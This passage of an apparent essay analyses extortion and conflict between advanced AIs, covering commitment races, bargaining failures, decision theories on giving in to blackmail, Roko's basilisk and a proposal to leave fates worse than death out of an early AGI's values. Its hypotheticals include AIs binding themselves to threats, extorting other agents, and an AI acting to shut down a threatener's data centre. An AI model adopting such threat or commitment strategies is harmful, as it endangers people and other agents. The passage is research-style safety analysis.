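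Neither side can settle this by asking, because both have reasons to lie. The AI would play down its concern for the minds and claim that it could not meet the demand. The company would claim to be committed whether it was or not. Fearon shows that, in his bargaining model, announcements a state can make without any loss to itself do not change the risk of war, since every state would announce whatever got it the best deal. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but the German government had expected such a warning whether or not it was sincere. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

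To be believed, Russia had to do something that a less determined country would have avoided, such as mobilising its army. Fearon notes that such signals often work because they create a real danger of war. The company might similarly prove it was serious by starting to run some of the suffering minds.

A side may also withhold the truth about its strength because revealing it would help its opponent. Before the war of 1904, Russia was almost certain that it could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than the Russians realised. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped them prepare for it. The company has the same problem if it wants to prove that its data centre exists, because the AI may find a way to shut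 the data centre down once it knows the location.

### Commitments that collide

Two agents can know everything about each other's values and costs and still end up in a fight neither wanted. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may bind their successors before either finds out, leaving demands that add up to 120% of the resource.

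Whether an AI should bind itself depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose two flexible AIs would take half each, a flexible AI would accept 40% from one that had bound itself, and two bound AIs would fight until nothing was left. An AI should then bind itself if it thinks the other is more than 80% likely to stay flexible. If each is 85% confident that the other will stay flexible, both bind themselves and get nothing. Better estimates would make these fights rarer but wouldn't eliminate them. If each AI binds itself one time in five, neither can do better by changing its behaviour, and they still fight 4% of the time.

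The same thing can happen when one side commits to a threat while the other commits to refusing. Suppose Bob expects someone to extort him, so he moves his money into a trust that can't pay ransoms while Alice is setting her timer. Alice wouldn't have set it if she had known about the trust, and Bob would have kept the money available to pay her if he had known about the timer.

Alice could prevent the disaster by adding a clause that disarms the timer if Bob has made himself unable to pay. But if Bob knows about the clause, he will set up the trust at once and Alice will not get her $1,000, so she has a reason to leave it out. DiGiovanni gives the same explanation for why his two AIs might not promise to withdraw if their demands collide. Each would expect the other to exploit the promise by demanding more.

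A moderate demand doesn't guarantee safety either. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, one AI insists on 50% no matter what, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. (Safe Pareto improvements, the subject of his agenda, are meant to make such collisions less harmful without changing what anyone demands.)

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that many agents would feel pressure to commit too early. He considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and don't care who started a dispute. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and it will give in to credible threats itself unless it is worried enough about its reputation. Among agents like these, the one that commits first controls the others. An agent counts as first if it commits before learning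 of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier in time.

The race is dangerous because an agent that stops to think may learn about a rival's commitment before making its own. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each think for a while about game theory, then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully.

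These two standards of fairness can differ only slightly. Suppose the AIs are dividing $100. The first values every dollar equally, and the second values a sum by its square root, so each extra dollar matters less to it than the last. The Nash solution gives the first AI about $67, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about $62 and leaves $38 for the second. If the first insists on its Nash share and the second on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, they demand about $105 in total and go to war over the extra $5.

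One objection is that an AI clever enough to rewrite itself would foresee this. Kokotajlo answers that the AIs would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each can gain by committing while it still knows little. Another objection is that brutal threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among humans. He replies that few people can make themselves keep a lifelong vow of revenge, whereas an AI might only need to change its code to keep one. Some AIs would also be harder to retaliate against than people are, and humans do behave this way where no one can enforce the law. A third objection is that an AI persuaded by "commit now, before the others do" would accept many other foolish arguments too, and so be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is right but wouldn't count on it. He calls his claims weakly held and doesn't say that disaster is the default outcome.

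The argument is strongest for agents that give in to any commitment they discover. If everyone knew that an AI ignored such commitments, nobody would gain by rushing to commit first. But a rival might already have committed itself, expecting an opponent that would give in.

A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, suggested that a superintelligence could protect itself by making its own commitment before it simulated its rival. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from growing into a disaster. However, if both AIs committed without simulating each other, they would be in much the same position as the pair that each demanded 60%.

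### Onlookers and later demands

Pressing the button gains Alice nothing from Bob, but it may show other people that she carries out her threats. Fearon observes that a leader may choose a destructive war over a compromise because compromising would show other states how reluctant the leader is to fight. Some historians explain the American wars in Korea and Vietnam this way. The Finns and the Chechens fought much larger opponents, and Fearon suggests that a small nation might also do this to become known as hard to subjugate, even if it expects to lose.

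Both motives can operate in the same dispute. Refusing costs Bob $9,000 more than paying, but it is worth it if his refusal prevents more than nine later demands for $1,000. Alice may likewise hope to recover her $500 from later victims. If they are trying to influence different audiences, both may be right. As in the chain-store game, this works only if the audience is unsure how determined Alice and Bob are.

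A target may also resist to impress the threatener itself. In Sechser's model, weak targets refuse some demands that they would accept if no second demand could follow. By fighting, they can convince the threatener that they are tough and so face a smaller demand next time.

A target may also refuse because the concession would make the threatener stronger. Suppose the tenth that the company demands includes data centres. The company could use them to run more suffering minds and demand a fifth next year. It might sincerely promise not to, but it would be tempted to break the promise once it had the extra power. Fearon explains preventive wars this way. A declining state may attack a rising one because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. If this were the only obstacle, the AI could offer something the company valued but couldn't use to make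 bigger threats.

### Whether more intelligent agents would avoid conflict

More intelligent agents should be better at finding deals, and they may be able to prove things in ways humans can't. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton (2022) considers how far this would help AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AI systems with broadly human-level abilities or better). In his optimistic case, they could copy themselves and let others inspect the copies. They might also jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty.

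Better proof would do most to prevent fights that result from hidden information. If Alice could easily prove that a timer was real, everyone with a real timer would offer the proof, and Bob could assume that any unproven timer was a fake. Bob would have to pay Alice whenever the timer was real, which would be bad for him, but no one would press a button. Economists call this kind of disclosure "unravelling", because once the people with the best evidence have shown it, others assume that anyone who stays silent has weaker evidence.

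Unravelling can fail when the evidence would also expose a weakness. Clifton suggests that copies of the two agents could inspect each other in private and report back only what a deal required. He argues that an efficient agreement is always available to agents that can reveal information on conditions and commit to respecting them. The company could then prove that it had a data centre without telling the AI where it was.

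Clifton gives three reasons why advanced AIs might still fight. An AI that took the time to design a more transparent successor might fall behind its rivals. AIs might also gain the ability to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect an opponent or redesign themselves, in which case they would be little better than humans at avoiding war. And even very advanced civilisations might be so complex that others could learn how willing they were to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations of them.

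The first two reasons apply while the tools for proving commitments are only partly developed, which may be worse than having none. Suppose Alice always has a real timer, and the evidence she can offer gradually improves, so Bob becomes increasingly likely to pay.

| Chance that Bob pays | Does Alice threaten him? | Average joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | $0 |
| 35% | Yes | $6,825 |
| 80% | Yes | $2,100 |
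| 95% | Yes | $525 |
| 100% | Yes | $0 |

When Bob rarely believes her, Alice makes no threat. When the evidence is just good enough to make a threat worthwhile, she makes one and usually has to carry it out. Losses fall as the evidence improves beyond that point. The figures are invented, but they illustrate Clifton's warning that more credible commitments could lead agents to make more threats and so increase the total losses from conflict.

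Perfect proof wouldn't prevent all collisions between commitments, since agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Intelligence might still help, because a cautious AI could wait or make layered commitments, so that if its demands clashed with another AI's, both would move to a second round of bargaining agreed in advance. DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs will probably find ways to limit the damage, but he worries that early AIs, or the people directing them, will first make crude commitments that prevent their successors from using anything better. He also reports, from informal experience, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these bargaining methods.

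If onlookers could inspect an agent directly, they wouldn't need to see it carry out threats to know that it would. Better proof of an agent's intentions should therefore also mean that fewer threats are carried out for the sake of reputation. But intelligence doesn't by itself change what an agent wants. An agent that would rather punish its opponent forever than accept less than its preferred deal behaves as if it had made a rigid commitment, even though it never chose to. Clifton thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely, but milder spite or a taste for risk would still reduce the number of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

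Because of these mixed effects, Clifton isn't sure that building AIs with stronger powers of commitment would reduce losses overall. He suggests also working on how carefully AIs reason about commitments, for example by writing a manual for human overseers on which kinds of reasoning to encourage and which to stop.

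## What decision theories say about giving in to threats

So far, Bob has decided whether to pay only after Alice threatened him, and he has paid whenever she seemed likely enough to press the button. If Alice can predict this, she threatens him because he is willing to pay. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that he should refuse even when the timer is running, because people who refuse receive fewer threats. Others find this absurd. The dispute is about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants.

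### A blackmailer who predicts her target

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, discuss a case called mechanical blackmail, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein described in 2015. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her target $1,000,000 each if published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs it only if she predicts that the target will pay. Her predictions are extremely good. The target receives her letter and has to decide whether to pay.

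If she never makes a mistake, people who would pay get a letter and lose $1,000, while people who would refuse get no letter and lose nothing. Now suppose she mistakes a refuser for a payer 9 times in 10,000. Ten thousand payers lose $10 million between them. Of ten thousand refusers, nine get a letter and lose $1,000,000 each, or $9 million in total. The average refuser is still $100 better off than the average payer. If the blackmailer always threatens payers, refusing is the better policy when

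*chance that she threatens a refuser < demand ÷ harm*

which here means a chance below 0.1%. (Yudkowsky and Soares write that the target should pay if the error rate is 0.011%, but this looks like a slip for 0.11%.)

With Bob's numbers the limit is 10%, the same as his critical risk, but he would compare each with a different probability. He compares his critical risk with the chance that Alice will press the button now that she has threatened him. He would compare the new limit with the chance that she both threatens a person who refuses and follows through.

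Hardly anyone disputes this arithmetic. The disagreement is over what it means for someone who already has the letter.

Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the act that will cause the best results on average, and treats everything the act can't affect as fixed. The letter has arrived and the program is running, so a causal agent pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act it would be most pleased to learn it had done. Someone who has the letter would expect to lose $1,000 on learning that they had paid and $1,000,000 on learning that they had refused, so an evidential agent also pays.

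In functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, a decision is the output of a mathematical function that more than one physical system can compute. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will show the same answer when they add 6288 and 1048. Similarly, a blackmailer with an accurate model of the target will reach the same answer as the target. A functional agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. If the output were "pay", the blackmailer would have foreseen it and sent the letter, whereas if it were "refuse", she almost certainly wouldn't have sent one. Paying therefore loses $1,000 and refusing loses $900 on average, so the agent refuses even after receiving the letter. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defends the same theory on the grounds that it handles cases that cause trouble for each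 of the two older ones.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, leads to the same answer through different reasoning. An updateless agent chooses a policy, meaning a plan for what to do in every situation it might face. In a comment on MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the researcher Abram Demski explains that the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility according to the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigned before observing anything. The agent then follows that policy whatever it observes.

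| Theory | What the agent compares once it has the letter | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The effects of each act from now on | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Evidential | What it would expect after learning that it had done each act | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Functional | Worlds in which its decision function gives each answer | $1,000 | $900 |
| Updateless | Policies, judged from before any letter came | $1,000 | $900 |

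A causal agent that foresaw all this would want to bind itself to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares note that causal and evidential agents would both pay for the chance to do so. It would be worth up to $1,000 to them if the blackmailer were infallible, and up to $100 if she made 9 mistakes in 10,000. Bob's trust that can't pay ransoms commits him to refusing, as long as he sets it up before Alice makes her prediction and she takes it into account.

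If she has already made her prediction, a causal agent sees no point in binding itself, because nothing it does now can change that prediction. Suppose the company studies a causal AI's code before launch and decides to threaten it, and on launch day the AI binds itself to resist extortion. The AI has a reason to commit to resisting threats that depend on later predictions, but no reason to include the company's threat in that commitment. A functional AI would refuse in both cases. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) points out that people rarely face this problem, because nobody has been predicting them in enough detail. Someone with a copy of an AI's software might be able to predict the AI that well.

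### XOR blackmail

Causal and evidential agents both pay in mechanical blackmail, but they act differently in XOR blackmail, another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases. The name comes from "exclusive or", the logical term for exactly one of two things being true. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A predictor who is known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true, and predicts what she would do if she got a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. The letter explains all this.

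Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. An owner who would pay gets the letter only when her house is sound. On average, she loses $10,000 to termites and $990 to the predictor. An owner who would refuse gets the letter only when she has termites. Her average loss is just the $10,000 from termites. Paying has no effect on the termites, but an evidential agent pays because, once the letter has arrived, paying would be proof that the house is sound. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a good enough predictor could reliably take money from such agents by sending them carefully constructed good news.

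A causal agent refuses because its answer can't change whether the house has termites. A functional agent also refuses, because its answer affects whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites.

Despite its name, XOR blackmail isn't a threat in the sense used here, since the letter writer does nothing to the house if the owner refuses. The equivalent for an AI would be a truthful message saying that either the AI is about to hand over a tenth of its resources or a distant civilisation is already tormenting a vast number of minds. An evidential AI might hand over the resources, but this would not help the minds, and refusing would not cause any suffering.

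### Whether refusing keeps threats away

With a perfect predictor, the functional agent never gets the mechanical blackmailer's letter, but this doesn't establish that nobody would threaten a sufficiently rational AI. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni says smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he finds several common arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident. He worries that these arguments lead people to undervalue technical work on preventing such conflict.

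The reassuring conclusion holds only if the threatener predicts the AI's policy and acts on that prediction. It also requires that the AI can recognise threats and that no threatener has committed itself first. These are strong assumptions for a threat of mass suffering.

For refusal to remain the better policy, threateners must predict it more accurately as the threatened harm grows. Such predictions can fail even when the two sides can meet, as when Stalin misjudged how the Finns would respond despite being able to send negotiators. With the AI's utilities from the running example (100 for keeping everything, 90 for paying and −1,000 if the minds suffer), refusing is better if the chance that a refuser is threatened and the threat is carried out is below about 0.9%. If the company threatens a thousand times as many minds, and the AI counts that as a thousand times as bad, the limit drops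 to about 0.001%. The argument for refusing is therefore weakest against the largest threats, where one mistake by the threatener can do more harm than thousands of concessions.

A cautious threatener doesn't need to predict very accurately who will pay, because she can leave doubtful targets alone. The mechanical blackmailer risks $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, so she should threaten only people she thinks are more than 99.9% likely to pay. Much of the protection for refusers in this case comes from how much she could lose. Alice, whose button destroys $1,100 and costs $55 to press, would expect to gain from threatening anyone she thought was at least 6% likely to pay, so she would threaten many people who were going to refuse.

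How the prediction is made may also matter. MacAskill makes this point about Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expects the agent to leave behind another box containing $1,000. She might base her guess on the fact that Scots tend to leave the $1,000 and the English tend to take it. She then isn't running anything like the agent's decision function, so on the most natural reading a functional agent would treat the connection as a mere correlation and choose as a causal agent does. Likewise, if the company uses the fact that the developer's previous systems paid blackmail to predict that this AI will pay too, a functional AI may have no more reason to refuse than a causal one.

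Some threateners would make their threat even if they could predict perfectly that the agent would refuse. A criminal might send the same message to every AI system he can reach without checking which ones pay. A vengeful threatener may not mind a refusal, and one who wants to frighten onlookers might prefer it. Refusing does nothing to prevent such threats, so a functional agent would pay $1,000 rather than lose $1,000,000. Functional agents therefore give in to some threats, and refuse when being an agent that refuses makes threats sufficiently rarer.

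To work this out, an agent has to know what kind of threatener it is dealing with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare agents whose beliefs about their situation are accurate, so the target of mechanical blackmail knows that the letter goes only to people the blackmailer expects to pay. The AI would have to infer such facts from a message whose sender may want to pass off a threat as a trade or a warning, and the baseline problem makes even honest proposals hard to classify. A functional agent can do without a definition of "threat", but it needs to know whether the sender would have behaved differently towards an agent known to refuse, which may be just as hard to find out. An agent that is too suspicious will ignore true warnings and turn down fair trades, while extorters will learn to disguise their threats as trades if it is too trusting.

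The assumption that nobody has committed first is the hardest to secure, because every threatener has an incentive to do so. Suppose the company bound itself long ago to threaten the AI and follow through, regardless of how it predicted the AI would respond. Refusing would no longer prevent the threat, and a functional AI that treated the company's commitment as fixed would give in. The AI could instead ignore such commitments, but as in any commitment race, that protects it only from a company that foresaw the AI's policy before committing.

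Functional decision theory doesn't determine which side should give way, partly because a threatener can follow it too. Yudkowsky and Soares write that functional agents always act as they would have precommitted to act, so they don't need to find commitment devices. If Alice were a functional agent, she wouldn't need a timer. If being known to press the button would make Bob pay, she would press it after a refusal, even though doing so would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. The backward induction that made her threat empty assumed that she was a causal agent.

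If Bob is also a functional agent, there are two stable outcomes. In one, Alice is certain to press the button if he refuses, and Bob, who knows this, pays. In the other, Bob is certain to refuse, and Alice, who knows this, doesn't threaten him. Which one they reach depends on which of them responds to the other's decision. A functional agent has to start with a map of these dependencies, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to draw this map from evidence is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Demski acknowledges a similar gap in updateless decision theory. He considers it optimal in a straightforward sense for games with one player, but says that this doesn't extend to games with several, which include threats. If Alice and Bob each believe that the other will be the one to respond, they are in a commitment race, and Bob loses his money.

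### What refusal costs when threats come anyway

A policy of refusal won't deter every threatener, and some of those it doesn't deter will carry out their threats. As before, the numbers here are invented, and an executed threat causes a billion years of agony in total across all the minds. Suppose there is one potential threatener, with a 50% chance of threatening an AI that is known to give in. An AI with that policy gets an average utility of 95. The result of refusing depends on how likely the threatener is to threaten an AI known to refuse and then carry out the threat.

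| Chance of an executed threat against a refuser | AI's average utility if it refuses | AI's average utility if it pays | Expected agony if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 95 | None |
| 0.2% | 97.8 | 95 | 2 million years |
| 0.5% | 94.5 | 95 | 5 million years |
| 1% | 89 | 95 | 10 million years |

At 0.2%, refusing is better by the AI's own values because it cares about its resources and what it can do with them, as well as about preventing suffering. But refusing leads to an expected two million years of agony that giving in would have avoided, so someone who cared more about preventing suffering would want the AI to give in. A decision theory can therefore be very good at getting an agent what it wants and still lead to more suffering than another theory would.

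The table understates the harm of paying in some respects. It assumes that a threatener always keeps its word once paid. If one paid threatener in 250 created the minds anyway, paying would lead to as much expected suffering as refusing does at 0.2%. The table also leaves out other harms of giving in, such as a stronger threatener and further demands.

An AI could also pay at random, only some of the time. A committed Alice gains from threatening Bob if he is more than one-third likely to pay. Suppose everyone knows that he pays 30% of the time. A profit-seeking Alice would leave him alone, just as she would if he always refused. An Alice who was going to threaten him regardless would destroy his money in 70% of cases instead of all of them. This works only if Alice can't predict the random choice. Bluffers would still threaten Bob, because a failed bluff costs them nothing. Paying at random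 helps much less when threats are cheap to carry out. With the $55 button, threatening Bob would become profitable once he paid more than about 5% of the time.

### The case against refusing

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing similar will ever happen again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because the victim is already being blackmailed, even if people who refuse are less likely to end up in that position.

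The case requires a very accurate blackmailer. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an agent following functional decision theory will refuse to pay $1 only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. If she is that accurate and still threatens the agent, it accepts ruin to save a dollar, and the theory's defenders don't deny this. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

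Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case is that functional agents thwart blackmailers and end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on who is counted. Among people who have received a blackmail letter, those who pay do far better. Functional agents come out ahead only if the comparison also includes people who never got a letter. He accepts that the wider comparison makes sense for an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime, but even then the best design depends on the environment. If someone were out to punish functional agents, the engineer would do better to build a different kind of agent.

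Yudkowsky and Soares answer that no decision theory is safe from someone who punishes its followers. They claim success only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what agents do, not on how they decide. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely, and MacAskill considers it weak to argue that a theory wins in a class of problems nobody can define.

Readers of Schwarz's post have defended refusal in other ways. One argued that the situations in which causal agents do better are less likely than those in which functional agents do. Schwarz agrees that selfish functional agents often do better on average, but he would rather test a theory on a wide range of decisions, however the agent came to face them. Another reader quoted a reply from the web forum LessWrong. According to this reply, the "you" who reads the letter might exist only in the blackmailer's imagination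 as she works out what you would do, and if you refuse, you are probably imaginary. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that no choice of his could make him hypothetical.

This reply is more persuasive when the target is software. The company might run a copy of the AI, show it a fake threat, and send the real one only if the copy gives in. An AI that reads a threat then has to consider that it may be the copy. If it is, refusing protects the original, and a causal AI would count this too because it is an ordinary causal effect. But with the utilities above and a threat that is certain to be carried out, a causal AI that expected the original to give in would refuse only if it were more than 99% sure it was the copy.

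MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. You must choose between two open boxes. The right one is empty and costs $100 to take. The left one is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you slowly to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from what you do. A functional agent takes the left box and burns to death. MacAskill argues that an agent that knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one, and that any plausible theory must be consistent with this.

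Demski replies that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across the whole process. Almost everyone disposed to take the left box finds it empty and saves $100, and the person looking at the bomb is the rare exception.

An AI that has verified the company's commitment is in much the same position, except that the minds in the data centre are the ones who suffer if the predictor is wrong. A person may be entitled to accept a tiny chance of burning to death in exchange for a small saving, but it is harder to see why an AI would be entitled to accept that chance on behalf of others. An updateless AI can take this into account by giving the minds' suffering more weight when it chooses its policy, but once it has chosen, it will keep to that policy even as the threat is carried out.

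The critics also propose ways to make an agent refuse threats. MacAskill suggests using causal decision theory to assess characters and dispositions as well as acts. It may then be right to become someone who refuses blackmail, even though each refusal is a mistaken act. Schwarz would change the agent's desires, making a causal agent so proud that it prefers ruin to submission. It would then refuse, and blackmailers would leave it alone for the same reason they leave functional agents alone. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes committing now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. It says this gives the same practical recommendations as functional decision theory without requiring anyone to call them rational, and accepts that it means taking the left box in a reworked version of Bomb.

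Developers choose an AI's dispositions before anyone has threatened it, so they can largely ignore whether refusal is rational at the moment of the threat. But these methods could have different side effects. A proud or vengeful AI would be harder to extort but better at extorting others, since its own threats would be more credible. A broad commitment made early could bind the AI to a policy it chose when it knew very little. *Reframing* mentions a 2023 attempt by Macé, Clifton and Kollin to let updateless agents take some account of what they learn, but expresses doubt that it works. MacAskill expects any serious answer to what we should program into an AI to be messy, and to depend on facts about the world and the AI's computing power.

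### Threats that nobody sends

If agents can respond to predictions of each other, one might be able to threaten another without sending a message. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. It is named after the LessWrong user who described it in 2010. Fear of this punishment is supposed to make people help now, before the AI exists and can contact them.

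This would work only if the target understood the imagined threatener well enough to know what it wanted and that it would follow through. The threatener would have to know that the target understood this and would give in. The target would also need a reason to take this threatener more seriously than all the others it could imagine.

Most writers who discuss the basilisk reject it because people are nowhere near meeting these conditions. Nobody can predict a future superintelligence's decisions in such detail, and it is just as easy to imagine a rival AI that punishes anyone who helped the first one. An AI that follows causal decision theory would gain nothing by punishing people for what they did before it existed. One that follows functional decision theory would have a reason to punish only if people responded to the prospect of punishment, so ignoring the threat removes the motive.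 Some people still worry that the imagined AIs' demands might not cancel out exactly, or that the threatener might have committed to its threat first.

A very capable AI might be able to model distant agents much better than humans can, so ignorance would protect it less from their threats. But refusing is also more likely to work against a threatener that never communicates with its target. Such a threatener can only find targets that will give in by predicting how they will respond, so if it can make the threat at all, it should be able to foresee a refusal.

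## The proposal to leave the worst outcomes out of an AI's values

A policy of refusal protects an AI only from threateners who foresee it and don't want to be refused. Developers could instead change what the AI wants, so that threatening mass suffering gets a threatener no more than threatening something less terrible. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, argues for doing this in early AGIs. He writes that an AGI's design should be "widely separated in the design space" from any design that would produce a fate worse than death, which means that no small change should turn the first design into the second.

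Yudkowsky imagines an AGI that contains V, an exact description of what people value. Its developers aren't certain that it will pursue V as they intended, or that it can resist extortion. V ranks every outcome, so it identifies the worst outcomes as well as the best. A fault could make the AGI pursue the worst outcomes, and an extorter could threaten to bring them about. He concludes that developers shouldn't put complete human values into an early AGI even if they know how.

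### Sign errors

Suppose V is 100 if people flourish, 0 if everyone is dead and −1,000 if there is mass suffering. An AGI that maximises V aims for flourishing. Then suppose the sign of every number is reversed by a programming mistake, or by a cosmic ray changing a single bit in a badly designed computer. The numbers become −100, 0 and 1,000, and the AGI pursues mass suffering as skilfully as it would have pursued flourishing. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a passage reposted from Yudkowsky's fiction, explains that an AI that maximises human values already knows how to minimise them and "lacks only the putative desire".

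Something like this has happened on a small scale. In 2019, OpenAI researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people would rate highly, and a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and found out when it had finished.

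If the AGI's goals give mass suffering the same value as death, a sign error turns the three values into −100, 0 and 0. The AGI would then want to end human flourishing, which would be a catastrophe, but it would have no reason to prefer torture to a quick death. (It would have no reason to avoid torture either, so it might do whichever was easier.)

Yudkowsky doesn't think developers can keep an AGI this far from causing human extinction. An AGI powerful enough to save the world would be able to destroy it if someone removed its internal limits. He compares this to a calculator adding 17 and 17, which is only a small error away from answering −34. Engineers deal with this by preventing the error. He thinks this is plausibly the best anyone can do about extinction, but that developers should be able to keep an AGI far from causing fates worse than death. Most simple goals, pursued without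 limit, would lead an AGI to kill everyone and use the matter for something else, but very few would lead it to keep people alive in agony.

Yudkowsky adds that he hopes the target really is small. The incidental s-risks described earlier give reason to doubt this, since an AGI might cause vast suffering as a by-product of some ordinary goal, much as factory farms do. Even if the target is small, that is reassuring only about accidents, because a threatener would aim for it deliberately, and an AI with complete human values gives the threatener a very bad outcome to threaten.

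His solution is meant for a Task AGI, an AI that carries out limited jobs for its operators. It would avoid any kind of impact on the world that its operators hadn't approved, so it wouldn't need a description of the worst impacts to avoid them. Reversing the sign of its goals, with or without first removing parts of them, wouldn't point it to anything worse than death.

This also rules out giving an early AGI the goal of learning all human values, because any information sufficient to work out V is also sufficient to work out its minimum. Yudkowsky makes a possible exception for an AGI that learns from examples labelled by people. The labellers could give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label, so that the AGI's goals don't distinguish between them. Lesser harms would get a different label, for consequences that the AGI should notice and describe to its operators. He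 warns that an AGI might still arrive at the true V indirectly, but thinks that merged labels would move it substantially further from the worst outcomes.

### The extortion argument

Yudkowsky covers extortion in two sentences. Written out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. Threateners aim at whatever the target disvalues most.
2. An AI that doesn't disvalue an outcome gives nobody a reason to threaten it with that outcome.
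3. The AI can do the work people need from it without representing the worst outcomes in its goals.

If all three are true, developers can remove the reason to threaten an AI with mass suffering and still get a useful AI.

The same three values show how this would work. Suppose a third party threatens mass suffering, and the AI thinks there is a 5% chance that it will follow through after a refusal. Refusing is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 on average. Without the threat the AI would have 100, so it should be willing to concede anything worth up to 55. If the third party threatens to kill everyone instead, refusing is worth 95 and the AI should concede no more than 5. In general, the most it should concede is

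*chance of execution × (100 − value the AI gives to the threatened outcome)*

An AI with complete human values therefore concedes up to eleven times as much to a threat of mass suffering as to a threat of death. If the labels are merged, mass suffering counts as 0, and the AI concedes at most 5 to either threat.

The difference grows as the threat becomes more credible. If there is a 10% chance that the threat is carried out, refusing is worth −10 to an AI with complete values. That is worse than everyone being dead, so the AI would let the third party kill everyone if that were the demand. An AI with merged labels would concede at most 10. In the earlier example, the company demanded a tenth of the AI's resources, a concession worth 10. Merged labels raise the probability at which the AI gives in to that demand from about 0.9% to 10%.

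Merged labels don't remove every reason to threaten mass suffering. If a threatener can get 5 with either threat, it will make the one that is easier and safer to carry out. A company run by people can't easily threaten to kill everyone, because that would include its own staff and owners. But it may be able to create suffering minds in a data centre at little risk to itself. If so, it would threaten suffering even though the AI regards this as no worse than death.

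Threateners also may not always aim at the worst outcome. If the third party wants a concession worth only 4, a 5% chance of killing everyone is enough to get it. As with Alice's buttons of different sizes, enormous threats are most useful to threateners who can't prove much, and merging labels discourages those threats most.

It is harder to fault the claim that nobody has a reason to threaten an AI with an outcome it doesn't mind, provided that the threatener knows what the AI minds. But this claim doesn't quite describe merged labels. An AI that counts mass suffering as 0 still disvalues it compared with flourishing, so a threat of suffering still works as well as a threat of death. To make it useless, the AI would have to be as content with mass suffering as with flourishing. (Whether the people behind the AI would then become the targets is a separate question.)

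How much useful work an AI can do without representing the worst outcomes probably depends on the work. An AI that designs vaccines may not need to know that some fates are worse than death. But an AI that manages power plants and data centres for millions of people would probably have to choose between bad outcomes at some point. A reader commenting on Arbital's copy of the essay, *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, doubts that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they disvalue. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, it has to compare this with being in pain.

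For extortion, though, what the AI's goals disvalue matters more than what the AI knows. An AI could understand human suffering well enough to describe it, while its goals treated that suffering as bad as death, but no worse. A threatener who understood those goals would then gain nothing extra by threatening suffering instead of death. Yudkowsky sets a stricter condition, which is that the AI shouldn't contain the information needed to identify fates worse than death at all, because he is also worried that an error might connect the AI's knowledge to its goals.

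### Forms of incompleteness and what they change

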